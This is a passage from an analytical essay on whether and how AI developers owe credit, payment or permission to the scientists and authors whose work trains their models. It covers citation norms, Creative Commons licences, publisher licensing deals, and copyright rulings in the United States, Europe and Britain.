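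The list would also let authors find out whether a developer had used their work, and object if they had not agreed to it. Mathematicians could check whether a supposed discovery was already in the training data, which outsiders can't do with a private corpus. Scientists ask for the data behind an experiment for much the same reason, so a developer that claims discoveries has reason to publish the list whatever it owes authors. Still, readers would use it as a record of what went into the model, and most of the people on it would gain nothing resembling credit.

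### Incentives and common ownership

Even if no author can claim credit for training, everyone may lose if authors stop getting credit. Wührl and colleagues argue that AI companies depend on a steady supply of good new writing, and that people will contribute less if they get nothing in return. They separate financial rewards from social ones. A company could pay for a whole collection under one licence without working out who wrote what, but a person becomes known as an expert only if others name them. Scientists depend heavily on such social rewards.

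There is little evidence that scientists will publish less. Wührl and colleagues cite reports that fewer people visit original websites once chatbots answer their questions, which hurts publishers who depend on advertising. Scientists don't depend on visits, and they need publications to get jobs, so they may well keep publishing and receive less credit for it. Those without an established name would lose the most. Naming sources in chatbot answers would remedy this. If a chatbot tells a reader the best temperature for KX-4 and names the four chemists who found it, they get their credit, and a separate acknowledgment for training would add almost nothing.

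Some mathematicians would rather change the profession's reward system. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to push the profession away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They want hiring to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. *AI and Mathematical Research*, by Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, also lists as a principle that scientific recognition "must be rethought". Gowers suggests that people might get used to theorems without owners, as they are used to unnamed stars. But while ownership of results still matters, he wants people to make an effort to credit ideas that AI may have used.

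Merton's principle that findings belong to everyone seems to favour free use. Bachman takes this view of proofs. He regards proven mathematics as a product of humanity, so he thinks using all of it to build systems that find further truths advances everyone's knowledge. Losing some individual credit, in his view, may be "the price to pay". He criticises the drafters of the Leiden Declaration for being willing to accept delays in results to preserve their values.

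Giving up credit for the sake of progress makes sense only where the two conflict. Naming a theorem's discoverer in a proof takes one line, but identifying every paper that improved a model's algebra may be impossible, so the argument is much stronger against requiring the second than the first. Juhász likewise imagines cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure from AI because they value the slow human process. That is a powerful objection to keeping AI away from important problems, but it doesn't apply to citation, because a developer can cite its sources without delaying a cure.

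Merton's own version of common ownership doesn't excuse leaving out credit either. It can justify using published findings without payment, but it leaves the discoverer a claim to recognition. It also gives a stronger defense to a laboratory that releases its model and data for common use than to OpenAI, which has released hundreds of proofs but not the model that produced them.

### Forms of credit

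Silvello lists three functions of citation: letting readers verify a claim, crediting contributors and showing where information came from. Most research on citation by language models deals only with verification. The practical proposals for acknowledging training data differ in which of these functions they serve.

| Form of credit | Verifies a claim | Credits people | Shows origin | Main difficulty |
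|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the corpora | No | Only the compilers | Roughly | Companies rarely disclose them |
| Publishing the corpus contents | No | Hardly, since everyone gets the same | For the model, but not for one answer | Listing titles is easier than releasing copyrighted texts |
| Citing sources in outputs | Yes | Yes, if the source is right | For that output | Misses ideas that nobody recognises |
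| Shares based on influence estimates | No | Yes, in proportion | In principle | Estimates are unreliable and need access to the model |
| Collective thanks or funding | No | Only as a group | No | Somebody must decide who benefits |

AI outputs already cite sources on a large scale. In *Cited by AGI*, Will DePue counted 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors in 722 of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts. That is about 23 per manuscript, an ordinary number, though a long list may still omit the most important reference. Calegari objects to the attribution in these manuscripts and also says that some of the manuscripts are wrong.

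DePue's ranking also shows how uneven this credit is. Osamu Fujino comes first with 120 citations, but they come from only 37 manuscripts about 12 groups of related results. If universities counted such citations, a company could alter mathematicians' standing by choosing which field to work on next. A citation may also be poor compensation. Hugo Duminil-Copin ranks seventh, with 87, but Calegari quotes his lament that OpenAI's announcement had touched every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

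Silvello describes a more ambitious kind of reference that would link an output to the training items that shaped it and give each one a weight. Credit could then pass from a source to the work it drew on. Suppose an answer about KX-4 draws 60 per cent of its content from a review, and half of that content came from the chemists' article. The chemists and the reviewers would each get 30 per cent of the credit. This would correct two faults of ordinary references, which go back only one step and often credit the person who summarised a discovery instead of the person who made it.

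Existing methods for passing credit on in this way work only inside carefully maintained databases that record where each entry came from. For a model trained on trillions of words, rigorously defining each source's share of credit is still an open problem, and influence estimates often pick out the wrong passages. Such errors would do more harm than an irrelevant search result, which a reader can ignore, because they would take credit away from the person who earned it. Authors would also have a reason to write whatever scored well, as some already cite whatever raises their citation counts.

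A company that owes a debt to many researchers can repay it better by funding their field than by paying for each document. If a company divided $100 million equally among 83.8 million documents, each would earn about $1.19. The same sum would fund a thousand research grants of $100,000. According to *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), AGMAI wants companies to finance the study of their AI-generated results through grants or conferences run by non-profit organisations. The group wants to help people understand those results, but the money would also give something back to the field that made them possible.

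A company could easily add a sentence to each announcement thanking the mathematicians whose work it trained on, without naming them. Naming them might do harm, because readers can take thanks to mean that the people thanked endorse the company, and many of these mathematicians have signed declarations against what it does.

Wührl and colleagues doubt that one method can serve everyone. A novelist may want payment and a scientist a reference, and some facts, such as that grass is green, need no attribution. They propose that creators, users and companies negotiate the rules for each field. That seems sensible for science, where researchers already broadly agree on which ideas deserve a reference.

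### A duty that falls on outputs

Many people in this debate hold a weaker view than the four-premise argument would establish. They think that whoever publishes a result owes credit for the specific ideas in it that a field still attributes to someone, however those ideas got there, but that training alone creates no debt to individual authors.

In May, after OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested that OpenAI list everyone who worked on the model as authors, as the physicists did for the Higgs boson. The post would leave out the mathematicians whose work was in the training data, even if someone could list them, because authors cite the work they rely on and don't make its writers co-authors. It found the reference section of the paper on the disproof healthy. Gowers holds much the same view.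 He sees no right that training infringes, but he favours crediting the ideas a model may have used. Bachman has doubts about individual credit but says that developers must deal with missing citations in AI-written proofs. OpenAI's own promise concerns the citations in its papers.

The weaker view avoids most of the difficulties because it doesn't depend on whether training counts as learning from papers or using them, and it requires only ordinary references. A company that publishes a proof has already made itself subject to the citation norm. The critics of OpenAI's August 2026 results could make their case with this view alone.

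It is less clear who has the duty when a chatbot answers a private question. A colleague who explains something over coffee doesn't give references, and a chatbot's answer isn't a publication. But the person who asked may put the answer into a paper and, as Wührl and colleagues warn, plagiarise without knowing it. The user remains responsible for the paper and should search for sources. But a company that sells its chatbot as a research tool knows what its customers will do with the answers, and is much better placed than they are to show where the answers came from.

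A duty that covers only recognisable ideas also favours authors whose work is already known. The chemists may get their reference if a referee happens to know about KX-4, while an obscure thesis with an equally specific idea goes uncited. Companies can reduce this unfairness by searching their own training data before they announce a discovery. That search would miss ideas the model had restated, so to find those, companies need specialists to read the proof before release, as nine mathematicians did with the unit-distance result.

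## Permission to train: licences, contracts and courts

Authors may object that nobody asked them before training, even if the developer cites every source it recognises in its model's answers. The citation norm doesn't support this objection, because scientists may build on a published result without asking, as long as they credit it. People who want a right to refuse training therefore need another argument. Some rely on copyright or the terms of open licences. Others say that authors never expected this use when they published, or object to what companies and governments will do with the models.

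Copyright seems to be the strongest ground for objecting to training, because a company has to copy papers to train on them, but the author often doesn't hold the right. Many journals ask authors to transfer copyright or grant exclusive rights, and then only the publisher's permission matters legally. Authors who post a paper on arXiv usually keep the copyright. arXiv's default licence lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives readers no right to copy it further, so whether a company may copy it in bulk depends on the exceptions in each country's law.

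### What an open licence requires

Creative Commons, a non-profit, writes standard licences that authors can attach to their work. Open-access journals commonly use its attribution licence, CC BY, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the work for any purpose if they credit it. Someone who shares the work must keep the author's name and the copyright notice, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. They can do this in any reasonable way, and a link to a page with the details may be enough.

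Two limits of the licence matter for training. It requires credit only from people who share the work with the public, and it imposes no conditions on uses the law already allows, such as fair use in the United States. Suppose the fictional chemists published their article on the catalyst KX-4 under version 4.0 of the licence.

| What the developer does | Must it credit the chemists under CC BY? |
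|---|---|
| Copies the article to its own computers and trains on it | No, since it has not shared the article |
| Publishes the training corpus | Yes, unless an exception applies, but a link for each article may be enough |
| Releases the model | Disputed |
| Offers a chatbot that prints a page of the article | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Offers a chatbot that gives the figure of 214 °C | No, because copyright does not cover facts |

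The dispute in the third row is about what a model contains. People who think the licence applies argue that a model is an adaptation of its training data, so releasing it shares the chemists' work. Opponents answer that the model's parameters record patterns, not the articles themselves. Experiments have found that some models can reproduce most of a famous novel but rarely reproduce text from an ordinary training document. A court might therefore find that a model contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of the article on KX-4.

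Creative Commons holds that its licence conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission, which depends on the country and the facts of the case. It has also argued that training should generally count as fair use in the United States. Creative Commons exists to make sharing easier, so it has reason to be wary of stronger copyright, which would also restrict researchers who mine texts for other purposes.

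In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed a different tool, CC signals, which would let the keepers of a collection attach a machine-readable request for anyone who trains on it. Under the draft, keepers could use one of four signals to ask developers to give credit, to support the collection with money or in kind, to contribute to the wider commons, or to keep the resulting AI system open. They could not use any of the four to refuse training. Creative Commons expected the signals to work partly as social norms, in places where the law gives keepers no right to insist. By Hart's test, the request for credit will become a norm only if people criticise the developers who ignore it.

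### Licences that publishers sell

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* objects that companies exploit licences written without AI in mind. This objection is weak for authors who chose CC BY, since they allowed use for any purpose, including commercial ones, and cannot withdraw the licence from people who keep to its terms. It is stronger for authors whose funder made the licence a condition of the grant, as Britain's main public research funder does. It is stronger still for authors who signed an ordinary publishing contract and later learned that the publisher had sold their work for training.

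In May 2024 Informa, the parent company of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, which owns Routledge, announced an AI deal with Microsoft worth $10 million in the first year. Authors said that nobody had told them about the deal, that they could not opt out and that they would get no extra payment, according to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. Ruth Clemens, a lecturer at Leiden University, complained in Times Higher Education's *Academic backlash publisher lets Microsoft train AI papers* that the publisher seemed to have kept quiet on purpose. Within weeks it emerged that Taylor & Francis expected to earn $75 million from AI companies, according to The Bookseller's *Wiley, Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press confirm AI partnerships*.

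TAA's *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI* (2024) reports that when an author of three Routledge books asked what was going on, an editor called AI licensing "a fundamental aspect of a publisher's role" and said the standard contracts did not let authors opt out of specific uses. If the editor read the contracts correctly, the authors had legally consented, but much as a person does by leaving a default setting unchanged, because they had signed a general clause whose later use they could not have foreseen.

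Wiley, another large publisher, earned $23 million from AI licensing in its 2024 financial year and $40 million in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* reports $49 million for the following year. The $40 million was about 2 per cent of Wiley's sales.

Publishers differ in how much choice they give authors about licensing their work for AI training. Boston College's guide for its researchers, *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI*, reports that some publishers signed licences on behalf of all their contributors without asking them, while others sent each author an addendum to accept or refuse. Cambridge University Press took the second approach. Johns Hopkins University Press let its authors opt out in 2025 and told those who stayed in to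 expect less than $100 per title from each licence.

Some researchers have an interest in what these contracts say about credit. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* found no standard terms among the deals it lists. Unsettled questions included how a model would take account of a retraction and whether the buyer would track sources well enough to link an answer back to the article. A publisher selling millions of articles could insist on such links, though no single author could. The publisher has some reason to do so, because links bring readers, but it gets its fee with or without them.

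Newer deals that charge for each use may suit authors better than lump sums for training data. In October 2026 several publishers agreed to share 20 million papers with an AI start-up that will pay for each use, so that AI agents can consult the papers as they work (Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026)). Clarke & Esposito's *Separation* (2026), a newsletter for the publishing industry, describes a rise in marketplaces for such content. Charging for each use requires a record of which paper the agent opened, and that record would also let the agent cite the paper, whereas a lump sum requires no such record.

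The MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors what they thought of training AI on their work, and some 850 replied. Most did not oppose generative AI itself, but they objected to companies taking work without rules, and many wanted consent, attribution or payment. The roughly one in seven who replied were probably those with the strongest feelings, and people who write books for a university press may not think like people who write physics articles. The survey is therefore better evidence that authors attach conditions to training than of how many would refuse it.

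### Objections to what the models will do

Some authors would object even if a company paid and credited them. The Leiden drafters mention warfare, oppression and mass surveillance among the possible uses of models that developers improve with mathematical proofs, and note that many mathematicians never expected their work to contribute to them.

Scientists have never had a veto over how others use their results. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory. Armies now encrypt their messages with methods based on it. Hardy, a pacifist, would have hated this, but a right to stop it would have made him the owner of his theorems, which Merton's norms don't allow.

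The objection does give authors a reason to act in other ways. They can turn down contracts with companies whose products they distrust, or campaign for laws on military AI. They can also ask for a clause in the publishing agreement that excludes training, and the Leiden drafters want mathematical societies to write sample agreements that include one. Such a clause protects the text of a paper but not the theorem in it, which anyone can still use.

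### Two judges on teaching people to write

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied the four factors of American fair-use law to training AI on books. They ruled within two days of each other and reached partly different conclusions.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a central library. The writers who sued had argued that the model would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was like complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

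Judge Vince Chhabria heard *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 writers sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important factor, the effect on the market. He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He expected training without permission to be unlawful in many cases, but he ruled for Meta because these writers had offered no real evidence that Llama was harming the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both rulings depended on the evidence before each judge. That May, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not.

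Alsup's comparison is close to Gowers's. Chhabria's answer does not depend on whether a model learns as a child does, because he was concerned with what people can do with the trained model. His argument suits novelists, who can lose sales to machine-written novels. Scientists don't sell their articles, but they would lose attention and priority to machine-written papers. Under the fair-use test, only harm to the market for the work counts, which for most subscription articles means the publisher's market, so even a judge who fully accepted Chhabria's theory would have no reason to count lost credit.

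Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies, and the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, and a judge approved it in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The money was for the piracy, since Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, though Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Only books registered in time with the Copyright Office qualified, so authors of journal articles got nothing. The default for trade and university-press books was an equal split between author and publisher, so a scholar whose book qualified could expect about $1,500 before legal fees, some fifteen times what Johns Hopkins University Press offered for a licence.

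### From ROSS to Elsevier

The first American appeals court to rule on training sided with the copyright owner. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 29 September 2026) concerned a start-up that had built a search engine for judges' opinions. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of their questions from the headnotes of Westlaw, a rival service. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a legal point. The court upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

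ROSS argued that its customers never saw a Westlaw headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), this argument failed because ROSS used the headnotes to build a product that, like Westlaw, helps people find the law, and the training step in between did not change that purpose. ROSS could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court rejected this reason, writing "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

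The ruling may not reach chatbots, because ROSS's system only returned passages from existing opinions and did not generate text. Copyright lawyers still expect other courts to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of "merger", the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Scientists have reason to hope that courts apply merger generously. "KX-4 works best at 214 °C" is nearly the only way to report that result, so owning the sentence would in effect mean owning the finding.

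The publishers' own deals may help them in court. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled that it was not fair use for a scientist at the oil company Texaco to photocopy eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* for his files, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence through a clearing house. Lawyers for writers and publishers now make the same argument about training. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, cites *Texaco* in a brief filed in the New York cases against OpenAI and argues that a robust market for training licences exists. Each contract that Wiley signs is evidence of such a market. But Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, because copyright owners lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one.

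Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, now has a case on each side of this disagreement. In July 2026 it joined Hachette, Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow in suing Google over the books and articles used to build Gemini (MediaPost, *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content*, 2026). They sued in New York, where *Texaco* is binding. Elsevier's earlier suit against Meta has moved to California, where Chhabria ruled on 22 October that it was related to *Kadrey*, so he will probably hear it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026).

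The suit against Meta is a class action, in which the named plaintiffs act for everyone with a similar claim. David Hansen, who directs Authors Alliance, doubts that many academics will welcome Elsevier as their representative, since some have boycotted the company over its business practices. He also fears a settlement that lets Meta train on Elsevier's articles under licence and brings researchers little (Hochstrasser, 2026, *Researchers don't want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier*). The publisher would then be consenting on behalf of authors who object that nobody asked them.

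### Europe and Britain

The European Union has settled more of this through legislation. A 2019 directive lets research organisations mine text for scientific purposes if they can lawfully read it, and publishers cannot forbid this by contract. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone else, including companies, unless the rights-holder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable.

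When an author transfers copyright to a publisher, the right to opt out goes with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* that licensing under Article 4 pays rights-holders, who are not necessarily the authors. The Amsterdam paper considers levies on AI companies as one way to pay authors.

The opt-out also has to be in a form that software can act on. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large image data set. One reason was that the picture agency's website had stated its refusal in ordinary prose, which the court did not think software could act on when LAION collected the image in 2021. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out but wants it expressed in standard, machine-readable forms. Biga adds that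 copyright would still protect creators when a model produces text, but only their wording.

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main data sets and the most heavily scraped web domains, so a summary might name arXiv but not the people who posted there.

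Two European courts disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because its parameters do not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of nine German songs' lyrics, since simple prompts reproduced them almost verbatim, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The facts differed, because the Munich case concerned memorised text.

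British law has no general exception for commercial training. The government proposed one with an opt-out in late 2024, but writers and musicians fiercely opposed it, and in March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option. An older exception lets people copy texts they can lawfully read in order to mine them for non-commercial research. Unusually, the copy must carry a "sufficient acknowledgement" of the source, unless this is impossible in practice. This condition resembles the citation norm, but developers of large models would most likely argue that they qualify for the exemption because acknowledgement is impossible in practice.

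### Lawful without credit, unlawful with it

The scientist at Texaco infringed copyright but did not offend his colleagues, because scientists routinely copied articles for their files. If he cited the articles he used in his own papers, he fully met the citation norm. Many researchers today download articles from the pirate site Sci-Hub and cite them correctly.

A company can also pay for permission to train on a paper and then fail to credit it. Suppose the chemists had published in a subscription journal, and the company bought a licence from the publisher. After training on the article, the company's model proposes a way to purify a new drug, and the company announces this as the model's own idea. An expert recognises the chemists' method. The licence covers the copying, and the chemists have no legal claim to the method unless they hold a patent. The company still owes them a reference,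 and would owe one even if all four had agreed in writing to the training.

The two wrongs also need different remedies. The company can add the missing reference to its announcement at any time, but it cannot easily remove one article's effect from a model's parameters. A right to refuse training therefore does little for authors who learn about the training afterwards.
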